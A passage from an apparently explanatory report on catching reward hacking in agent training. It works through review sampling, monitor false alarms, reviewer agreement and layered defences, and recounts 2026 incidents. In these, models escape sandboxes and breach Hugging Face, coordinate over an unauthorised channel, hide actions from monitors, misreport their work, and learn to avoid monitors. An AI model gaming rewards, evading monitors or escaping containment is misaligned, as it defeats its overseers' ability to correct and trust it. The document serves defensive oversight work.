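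Half an hour isn't enough to read a long trace. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, averaged 65,100 tokens. Assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a run of that length would take more than three hours to read, and a run of 500,000 tokens would take 25 hours. *SearchAuditor* had Claude Opus 4.6 first suggest where the errors might be, because reading every trace in full was considered too slow. In half an hour, a reviewer can only search a long trace, so what they find depends on what guides them to the relevant parts.

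Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 tasks with 64 runs each, and reviewing a run takes half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25. Reviewing all 64,000 runs would cost $1.6 million, more than three times the $480,000 of compute that Mechanize estimates it took to produce them. It would also take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

### What a random sample can establish

Reviewing 300 runs chosen at random costs only $7,500. If a share p of all runs are hacks, the probability that n random reviews find none is

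(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest hack rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small p is roughly

p = 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who finds no hacks in 300 random reviews can be 95% confident that the rate of hacking is below about 1%. Finding one hack raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and finding two raises it to 2.1%.

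The limit depends on the number of reviews and hardly on the number of runs, so sampling is affordable for large training runs. But a 1% limit still allows for as many as 640 hacks in 64,000 runs. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 reviews, which cost $75,000.

The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every hack. If they recognise only 70% of hacks, 300 clean reviews give a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%. A low overall rate can also hide a serious problem on a single task. If the agent hacks one of the 1,000 tasks in all 64 runs, those hacks make up 0.1% of all runs, and a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing them all (own arithmetic).

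The same rule shows how far human review supports Zeng and colleagues' count of 409 hackable environments. Reviewers checked the first 49 and found no false positives, so the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 3 ÷ 49, or about 6%. On that basis, up to 25 of the 409 environments could have been counted by mistake (own arithmetic).

Even this limit applies only if the first 49 environments resemble the rest, since the team didn't choose them at random. To estimate how many hacks the judge missed, people would have to read some of the 1,216 passing runs that it classed as honest. Reading a random sample of 300 would again cost $7,500 at the assumed price.

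### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor can direct reviewers to suspicious runs, but if hacks are rare, most of its flags may be false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the 64,000 runs are hacks, and that the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. That accuracy is about the same as that of the best monitors on METR's MALT dataset.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
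| Hacks | 1,152 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Honest runs | 3,136 | 59,584 | 62,720 |
| Total | 4,288 | 59,712 | 64,000 |

Of the 4,288 flagged runs, 1,152 (27%) are hacks. Among the unflagged runs, about one in 470 is a hack. Finding a hack therefore costs about $93 among the flagged runs and $11,700 among the unflagged runs.

These figures depend strongly on how common hacks are. The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only the hack rate.

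| Hack rate | Share of flags that are right | Unflagged reviews per missed hack | Cost of reviewing every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 4,700 | $83,000 |
| 2% | 27% | 470 | $107,000 |
| 20% | 82% | 39 | $352,000 |

A developer who has nearly eliminated hacking should expect almost every flag to be false, even if the monitor is as good as before. A rise in the share of correct flags can mean that hacking is becoming more common.

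Leaving out failed runs makes review much more efficient, because a run must earn the reward to count as a hack. If a quarter of the runs pass and the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest passes, it flags 1,888 of the 16,000 passes, and 61% of those flags are correct. About one in 110 of the unflagged passes is a hack, compared with one in 470 unflagged runs when failed runs are included. The developer doesn't need a better monitor for this, only the rewards the grader has already recorded (own arithmetic throughout).

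### Dividing 1,000 reviews

Some of the review money should go towards checking tasks before training starts. If a lab uses a task five times with 64 runs each, one faulty grader affects 320 runs. At $25 a review, having five engineers check the task, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Pro, would cost $125, or about 39 cents per run. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered quality control harder to scale than finding experts, so labs may find the money more easily than people who can manage the work.

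Suppose that the developer can then afford 1,000 reviews of runs, at a cost of $25,000. The split depends on whether the aim is to measure hacking or to discover new hacks. For measurement, the standard result from survey statistics is to give each group a number of reviews proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of runs in the group and p is the share that are hacks. Large groups need more reviews, and so do groups with a mixture of hacks and honest runs. The formula gives 921 for the flagged passes and 1,338 for the unflagged passes, so about 41% of the reviews should go to the first group and 59% to the second.

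A random sample of unflagged passes will usually turn up common hacks, but it's a slow way to find rare ones. The developer can keep 300 reviews for that sample and move the other 300 or so to runs that deserve attention for some other reason:

| Runs to review | Reviews | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagged passes | 400 | $10,000 | Estimate the share of flags that are right, to within about 5 points |
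| Random unflagged passes | 300 | $7,500 | Estimate what the monitor misses |
| Unflagged passes with the highest reward | 150 | $3,750 | Find the hacks that affect training most |
| Unflagged passes with novel behaviour | 150 | $3,750 | Find new kinds of hack |

When every pass earns the same reward, the third group should contain the passes with the largest advantage, such as the only pass among the attempts at a task. For the fourth group, reviewers can use a map of actions like Hodoscope's to see what the agent has started doing since an earlier version.

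The first two numbers follow from the statistics, but the equal split between the last two is only a starting assumption. After each round, the developer can move reviews towards the group where reviewers found more new kinds of hack. A reviewer who has confirmed ten examples of the same hack will learn little from an eleventh, so it also makes sense to limit the number of reviews per pattern.

The estimate of the overall hack rate must exclude the two targeted groups, because their runs aren't typical. Even so, the 700 random reviews give a better estimate than 1,000 drawn at random from all runs. On a true total of 1,280 hacks, the standard error is about 90 with the 700 reviews and about 280 with the 1,000 (own arithmetic).

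This plan leaves out failed runs, which reviewers could read to check whether the grader is rejecting honest work. Anthropic recommends reading failures for this reason. Reviewers could detect a common false fail by reading a small separate sample of perhaps 50 failed runs.

### Why sampled review deters hacking poorly

Reviewing a random sample of runs can measure how often an agent hacks, but it does little to discourage hacking. If people review 1,000 of the 64,000 runs and remove the reward from each hack they find, a hack has a 1.6% chance of losing its reward. That is far below the 80% in the earlier deterrence example, and below even the 8% needed with the most severe penalty. A rare but severe punishment may deter a person, but an agent in training responds only to the rewards and penalties that its runs actually receive.

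Delay makes this worse, because the training algorithm can update the weights soon after a group of runs finishes, while a queue of half-hour reviews may take days. By the time a reviewer confirms that the agent copied the date parser's fix, the algorithm may already have trained the model on that run.

Review is much more effective when a confirmed hack leads to a repair. If the reviewer finds that the agent could get the fix from a package registry, the developer can freeze the registry and stop that hack in every later run. Developers can also use confirmed hacks and false alarms to calibrate the monitor, which then checks all runs. Anthropic similarly recommends having people read a sample of traces every week and reserving larger studies by trained reviewers for calibrating model-based graders or judging subjective work.

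A developer who wants people to confirm penalties could instead have them check every flagged pass. In the example, the 1,888 reviews would cost $47,200, about a tenth as much as the compute. This would keep the monitor's 90% catch rate and remove most of its false alarms. But the reviews would take about 940 hours, a full week's work for 24 people, and training would have to wait or leave out the flagged runs in the meantime (own arithmetic).

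### How often reviewers agree

All the calculations so far assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct. One way to test that assumption is to have several people review the same trace. Researchers often report the level of agreement as kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Reviewers mostly agree when the question is simple. In *Hippo* (2026), a paper on web agents, two people judged whether 200 runs that the grader had accepted were genuine or lucky successes, and they disagreed on five. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which introduced the TRACE benchmark, three software engineers labelled hacks in coding traces, with a kappa of 0.82 for their agreement. They rejected more examples in subjective categories, such as making a solution needlessly complex or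 manipulating the program while it runs.

Naming the type of hack is harder. A reviewer for *hacktrace* (2026) labelled 305 runs without seeing the model judge's labels, and chose the same category as the existing label in 78.5% of cases. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as hard-coded answers and special cases. Confusing two such categories hardly affects the decision to remove a reward, but it could lead the developer to choose the wrong fix.

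People agree least about where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer science students chose the same step as the cause of a failure only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Three annotators marking individual errors for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.538. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

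Higher agreement doesn't always mean better review. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for 1,794 coding traces, because labelling more than 63,000 steps by hand would have cost too much. Two people then checked each failed run, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.78–0.94. A model also helped the students in *LongRCA Bench*, but it only summarised the events and didn't suggest a cause. The tasks differ in other ways, but some of the higher agreement in *Failure as a Process* may have come from two people accepting the same draft.

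OpenAI's audit used a better order, in which engineers formed a judgement from the task, the tests and the reference fix before reading the automated analysis. Reviewers of flagged runs could likewise record a verdict before seeing the monitor's explanation. This takes longer, because they have to find the suspicious step themselves, so it may be practical for only part of the sample.

### Expertise and the question reviewers answer

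Agreement between reviewers also can't reveal a mistake they all make. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert checked 30 runs that humans had labelled successful in AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs, and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the task asked for an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone. With only 30 runs, the true share of failures could be anywhere from 14% to 44% (own arithmetic), and another expert might have been more lenient.

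People who maintain a project can find faults that both its tests and an outside reviewer would miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without being told which patches came from AI. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

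That half isn't a rate of reward hacking, because maintainers rejected patches for several reasons. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

Expert review can be inconsistent. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. They lacked the usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since the original decisions. METR adjusts for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, but its error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which has a 95% interval of about 54–80%. Because of this uncertainty alone, an adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63% (own arithmetic).

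When checking for reward hacking, the developer should ask reviewers a narrower question than whether to merge the patch. A reviewer of the date parser could first decide whether the parser follows the day-first setting for any text that includes a time, then whether the agent used forbidden information, and only then comment on code quality. METR's form similarly separated faulty behaviour from poor quality. A rejection for poor quality may justify a lower reward, but it is not a reason to treat the run as a hack.

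### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers raise false alarms too, and these matter most in random samples, where real hacks are rare. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of hacks and mistakes 5% of honest runs for hacks. Among the 300 random unflagged passes in the plan above, the reviewer would find about two real hacks and raise about 15 false alarms. The table shows how second opinions change these numbers, assuming reviewers make their mistakes independently (own arithmetic).

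| When a run counts as a hack | Hacks caught | Honest runs wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says so | 80% | 5% |
| Any of three says so | 99% | 14% |
| At least two of three say so | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three say so | 51% | 0.01% |
| One says so, and at least one of two others then agrees | 77% | 0.5% |

*TRAJDEBUG* required all three annotators to agree, which keeps doubtful labels out of a dataset but would miss nearly half of the hacks here. The last rule is the best value for random samples, because most runs need only one review. Its advantage disappears if the reviewers share a blind spot, for example because they all rely on the same language model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about how to stop contractors from using language models. If a contractor's model is similar to the monitor, the human check may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

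Reviewer fatigue is another likely source of error. Anthropic lists it among the weaknesses of reading traces but doesn't measure it. A person who spends half an hour on each run can review 16 a day. If one in 110 unflagged passes is a hack, that person would see a real hack about once every seven working days (own arithmetic) and could easily stop expecting one.

An agent's explanation could mislead people as well as model monitors. A reviewer with half an hour and little knowledge of date parsing might accept a confident explanation of why the code treats the default setting differently. To limit this, the reviewer can judge the actions and final code before reading the agent's messages. If the messages change the verdict, a second reviewer should look at the run.

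Developers can measure these errors by mixing runs with known answers into the queue. Runs logged using a planted shortcut or passing an impossible task are certain hacks, and honest solutions from people are certain non-hacks. If a reviewer recognises 45 of 50 known hacks, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79–96%, and the test costs $1,250 at the assumed price (own arithmetic). The developer can then use the measured rate in the rule of three. The known hacks also give reviewers something to find, but they need to include subtle examples, since a reviewer who notices every edited test file may still overlook a parser written for three particular dates.

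## Combining the layers in a training run

After building these layers, a developer has to decide when to use each one and what happens when it flags a run. The flag could remove the run's reward, alert a researcher or halt training. This choice affects what the agent learns and how far the developer can trust that layer later.

### The order of operations

Before training, the developer should:

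1. Seal the environment, then try the end-state check on the starting state, several correct solutions and several wrong ones.
2. Attack the grader, repair it and confirm that honest solutions still pass.
3. Confirm that every training task has an honest solution.
4. Set aside held-out tasks, planted shortcuts and a monitor that will never influence the reward.
5. Write down which results will stop the training, before there are any results to argue about.

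During each run, rules block forbidden actions, such as downloading a newer release of the date library. The grader then checks the end state in its own sandbox, and a monitor reads the traces of runs that passed.

Failed runs need sorting too, because some fail through no fault of the agent. The training design in *IQuest-Q1* counts a run as a failure if the agent made a mistake, ignores it if the environment broke, and holds the sample back if the grader broke. Suppose two of eight runs fix the date parser, but the sandbox crashes before the grader can test one of them. If training counted the crash as a failure, that fix would get an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six real failures (own arithmetic).

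IQuest Research also compares runs only if the same version of the grader scored them. Without this rule, if a developer repaired the date tests halfway through scoring a group of runs, a hack that passed the old tests could outscore honest work that failed the new ones.

Each time the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, they measure the held-out gap and the use of planted shortcuts, and people read a random sample of unflagged passes. The developer can also repeat the attack on the graders using the current agent, which may now be stronger than the original attacker. Old checkpoints are worth keeping in case training has to go back to one.

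Before release, the developer uses the sealed held-out set and asks people outside the training team to review the evidence. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage in September 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

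A small first release can reveal failures that pre-deployment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that showed such failures during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### What each layer may do

In the table, a veto means removing a run's reward or dropping the run from training. The division is a suggestion based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

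| Layer | Sets the reward | Vetoes a reward | Raises an alarm | Stops the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Yes | No | If the pass rate jumps | No |
| Rules for known hacks | No | Yes | Yes | Only if an agent leaves the sandbox |
| Monitor used in training | No | Yes, after testing | Yes | Only if an agent leaves the sandbox |
| Human review of flagged runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
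| Held-out tests and tasks, planted shortcuts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reserved monitor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of random unflagged passes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

At least one layer must never affect the reward. If the agent loses reward when a monitor flags it, as in the Qwen Team's training, a fall in flags may only mean that the agent has learned to avoid the monitor. A measurement that played no part in training can show whether the agent hacks less.

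A reserved monitor can influence training even if its flags don't affect the reward. If a developer drops the runs it flags, the agent learns from the hacks it missed. Choosing between checkpoints by their flag rates has a similar effect. Even using the monitor only to stop training has some influence, because a developer who restarts with new settings until it flags nothing may have found settings that produce hacks it can't detect. The developer should therefore consult the monitor rarely and record each use.

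A reserved monitor can still lose accuracy, as the independent judges did in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. It should therefore use different evidence than the monitor used in training does, and people should check some of its verdicts.

A layer can enter the reward by mistake, so keeping it out takes engineering. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic traced this to several configuration errors. It later added an escape-attempt classifier to its higher-risk training environments, and modified the classifier so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. One way to do this would be to end the episode and leave it out of the update, without a penalty.

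The pipeline in *IQuest-Q1* has three layers, all of which affect what the agent learns. Two are the blocking rules and trace audits described earlier. The other is preparation, in which IQuest Research removes leaked answers before the agent starts. For bug-fixing tasks, it keeps the repository's history only up to the starting version. For tasks about recreating a program, it builds a fresh environment with the compiled program and its documentation but no source code.

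The reinforcement learning design also includes penalties for reward hacking, but a model's diagnosis can affect the reward only if the execution record supports it. This should help when a monitor flags a run for something the agent never did. A developer who copied the pipeline would still need to measure separately how well it worked.

### How much gets through

Suppose that a repaired end-state check accepts 20% of hacking attempts, a set of rules misses 30% and a model monitor misses 20%. These rates are assumptions. If the misses are independent, the share of hacks that escape all three layers is

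0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

Now suppose that 5% of hacks escape all three for a shared reason, and that the rates above apply to the rest. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.012 = 0.0614, or 6.1%.

About four fifths of the hacks that get through now come from the shared blind spot. The table shows the effect different improvements would have (own arithmetic).

| Defences | Hacks that escape, independent misses | Hacks that escape, with a shared blind spot |
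|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 20% | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three layers | 0.15% | 5.1% |
| Keep the three layers and halve the blind spot | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Halving the layers' shared blind spot catches more reward hacks than adding another layer or improving all the existing ones. Each extra layer also adds its own false alarms, so more honest work is wrongly flagged.

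A developer can check for shared misses by running every layer on the same set of known hacks. If the misses are independent, two or three out of 200 hacks should escape all three layers, compared with about 12 in the example with a blind spot. The test can't cover hacks that nobody has discovered, so it tends to underestimate shared misses.

### How training multiplies the survivors

The percentages above describe a single batch of runs. The effect of further training depends on whether hacks get past the defences by chance or through a weakness the agent can exploit again.

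If hacks escape detection by chance, a hack earns an average reward of 0.012. An honest attempt at a task with a 20% pass rate earns an average of 0.2, so training discourages hacking. By the inequality in the section on flagged runs, this holds for any task that honest attempts pass more than 1.2% of the time.

A hack in the shared blind spot earns 1 every time. Suppose that 1% of runs are hacks at the start and 5% of those fall in the blind spot, which is one run in 2,000. Assume also that each round of training raises the odds of this hack by 10%. After n rounds, the odds are

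(1 ÷ 1,999) × 1.1ⁿ.

The hack makes up about 6% of runs after 50 rounds, half after 80 and 87% after 100 (own arithmetic). Behaviours don't grow at a constant rate in real training, but the small model that Wong and colleagues trained similarly went from almost never trying its loophole to using it in most attempts.

In this model, halving the blind spot delays the hack by only seven rounds, and making it ten times smaller delays it by 24. Better filtering gives the developer more time to find the hack and repair the grader, but the hack will still take over if nobody repairs it.

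### Why layers miss the same hacks

Layers can share a blind spot for several reasons:

- **One model family.** If the agent, the monitor and the final judge are versions of the same model, they may all regard searching the repository's history as normal debugging. IQuest Research uses its own model to help build coding environments, so the model's assumptions could end up in the tasks as well.
- **The same evidence.** Two monitors that both rely on the agent's reasoning can accept the same misleading explanation.
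- **One reference answer.** If the maintainers' fix mishandles time zones and the developer bases both the reward tests and the held-out tests on it, both sets will accept the mistake.
- **One list of hacks.** Rules, monitor instructions and reviewer training often come from the same past cases.
- **One log.** An action missing from the log is invisible to every monitor and reviewer that depends on it.
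- **One drafted verdict.** Reviewers who read the monitor's explanation first may repeat its error.

Anthropic found a problem of shared evidence when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems outside the security tests they were running. In one, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it wasn't. Anthropic later ran new monitors on the recorded traces. Those that read reasoning after a run would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's explanation, but those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor from another developer would have read the same explanation, so the incident doesn't show that a shared model family caused the failure.

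In its first search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 traces but missed a set of tests that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million traces, using an initial scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case of similar severity. Because Claude had also produced the traces, it would be worth having people read a random sample of those it cleared.

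The risk of a shared log is also real. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

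To reduce the chance that every layer misses the same hack, the developer can choose layers that rely on different evidence. A rule can use network records, one monitor can read the agent's actions without its reasoning, and a reviewer can run the code on new dates. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations add another kind of evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is using these classifiers alongside automated investigators. However, the experiments on probes described earlier show that training can weaken them too.

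### Signals to watch together

No single measure shows whether an agent is hacking more, so the table combines four: the average reward, the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests, the share of passing runs that the monitor flags, and the hacks that people find in a random sample of unflagged passing runs. Each pattern suggests an explanation to investigate but doesn't prove it.

| Reward | Held-out gap | Flag rate | Hacks in unflagged passes | Likely explanation | Next step |
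|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Low and steady | Few or none | The agent is improving | Continue |
| Rises | Widens | Steady | More | A new hack that the monitor misses | Pause and repair the grader |
| Rises | Widens | Steady | Few or none | Code fitted to the visible tests, perhaps by honest oversight | Read submissions that pass only the visible tests |
| Rises | Steady | Rises | Few or none | Copied answers, which also pass held-out tests, or more false alarms | Review the flagged runs |
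| Steady or rises | Steady or widens | Falls | More | The agent has learned to avoid the monitor | Pause and check with the reserved monitor |
| Falls | Steady | Falls | Few or none | A repair has removed a hack, or now rejects honest work | Read failed runs |

The most misleading pattern is a falling flag rate combined with more hacks in unflagged runs. Suppose that two checkpoints each produce 16,000 passes, that three quarters of the monitor's flags are correct, and that people read 300 random unflagged passes from each checkpoint.

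| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged passes | 1,280 (8%) | 480 (3%) |
| Correct flags | 960 | 360 |
| Hacks in 300 unflagged passes | 1 | 9 |
| Estimated hacks the monitor missed | 49 | 466 |
| Estimated share of hacks caught | 95% | 44% |

The flag rate has fallen by more than 60%, but the estimated number of hacks has fallen by less than a fifth, and the monitor now misses most of them. The estimates are rough because the samples are small, but even at the edges of the 95% intervals, the monitor caught at least 78% of hacks at the earlier checkpoint and at most 59% at the later one (own arithmetic).

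Updating the monitor can also change the flag rate. After each update, the developer should run the new version on some old traces to avoid mistaking a jump in flags caused by the monitor for a change in the agent.

### Anthropic's faulty environments

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, and it kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviours and changed the training environments. Fixing only the tasks where people noticed the notes would probably not have been enough, because the model had also started writing them on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer.

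By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, required rewards and environments to follow a common specification, and made every repaired environment pass a new review before returning to training.

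During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share that agents could hack was smaller. Some reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Requiring two reviewers to agree before dismissing a flag would also help. If each wrongly dismisses 20% of correct flags, and they judge independently, both would dismiss only 4% (own arithmetic, with an assumed error rate).

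After the security incidents became known in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built the classifier for escape attempts. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on hackable environments to study the effects. It suspects that its earlier repairs prevented worse incidents, but it can't be certain because no production model went through the same training without the repairs.

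### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary cause was agents trying to look up answers to their tasks. The table summarises what went wrong at each layer, based on that post and OpenAI's longer technical report.

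| Layer | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed or is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Task check | No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks | More graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Reward | Earlier training had rewarded some runs that probed or exploited their environment, and probing became more common | Severity-based thresholds for intervening during training |
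| Sandbox | Supposedly isolated agents could all reach the same software service | Stronger isolation, with separate network controls at two levels |
| Trace monitor | OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning but didn't run them on these tests | Mandatory monitoring when models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in training or evaluation |
| Alarm and stop | Staff saw warning signs in late May, and in June responders advised that the test didn't need to stop | Automatic alerts and clearer rules on who can stop a run |

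The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task (own arithmetic). Some of these tasks may just have been very hard, but the pattern supports checking that tasks are solvable before using them. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to do this, because agents often look for another route when they can't complete a task.

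The weakest point was arguably the response to the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, responders had connected suspicious activity to the security test. More monitoring would have helped only if somebody with the authority to stop the test had understood the alerts.

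Under the new rules, the most severe alerts call staff at any hour. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule needs a monitor with a much lower rate of false alerts than a veto does. In the earlier example of 64,000 training runs, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would raise more than 3,000 false alerts, while one that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would raise about six (own arithmetic).

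OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had also used what it learned from the incident to make its retrospective monitoring better at recognising this behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar problem.

METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what earlier training had rewarded and of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

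### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

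The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards, which cover most of the stages above:

- Agents and people check the training tasks for faults, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- Automated graders can't see the agent's reasoning.
- Checkpoints from the training run attack the sandbox and every service that the agent could reach, after a safety analysis.
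- The system stores traces in a form that nobody can alter later.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model. They also need to be enforced during training. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out.

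The agents still found weaknesses in the strengthened system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws before training resumed, but the results are a reason to repeat the attacks with each stronger model.

By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment after deployment.

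A developer that writes its own safety case also has an interest in accepting it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether monitoring would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of an earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

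## Whether a stronger grader removes the need to check the grader

Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research can check a developer's monitors, but their methods can be wrong too. The same problem arises in the date-parsing task. The developer trusts the tests because they reject several wrong fixes, but an attacker then finds hacks that those fixes didn't cover. A language model decides which attacks count as hacks, and people check a sample of its verdicts. Those people are tested on runs with known answers, which also depend on someone's judgment.

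### The regress

A developer has good reason to trust a grader only if something has checked it. The checker can also make mistakes, so it needs checking too. Since nobody can keep adding checks forever, at least one checker has to go unchecked.

A stronger grader still has to be checked, because the developer needs some way of finding out that it is stronger. *The Verification Horizon*, for example, describes an agent that the Qwen Team built to evaluate entire software projects, because no fixed set of tests could cover everything such a project should do. To find out how well the evaluator worked, the team compared its scores with the results of the original projects' tests. If the evaluator noticed a real fault that the tests missed, this counted against the evaluator.

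The argument doesn't show that the unchecked part is wrong, or that all graders are equally doubtful. Two checks that rely on different evidence can support each other, even if neither is a final authority. The developer needs to know how many errors remain and whether the agent will find them during training.

The best argument for strengthening the grader is that repairs accumulate. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, each accepted repair stays in place, so the next attack has to get past all of them. The model making the repairs was weaker than the models that later attacked the result, yet those attacks succeeded less often. If this kept working, each generation of models could prepare tasks for the next, and no grader would have to be as capable as the agent it grades. Old hacks can also stop working. On Terminal Bench and SETA, once grading took place in a separate sandbox, all three test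 models did worse with a list of published exploits than without one, perhaps because they looked for holes that no longer existed.

The argument against trusting repaired graders is that a checker removes only the errors it finds, which leaves the ones it is worst at finding. An agent in training may also search for those errors for much longer than the checker did. Attackers who could read the repaired graders' code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. If every generation of models shares a blind spot, such as treating a search of the repository's history as normal debugging, the repairs will never cover it.

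These arguments are compatible. Strengthening a grader can make hacks much rarer, but it doesn't reveal how many are left.

### What the theorem on hackable rewards proves

The theoretical argument against trusting any grader comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Their theorem concerns policies. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. With J_train for a policy's average training reward and J_true for its average true reward, the definition of hackable from the first section means that some pair of policies π and π′ has

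J_train(π′) > J_train(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If the agent can adopt any policy, including those that choose randomly between actions, the rewards are unhackable in only three cases: the training reward is the same for every policy, the true reward is the same for every policy, or both rank all policies in exactly the same order. Only the third case is useful to a developer.

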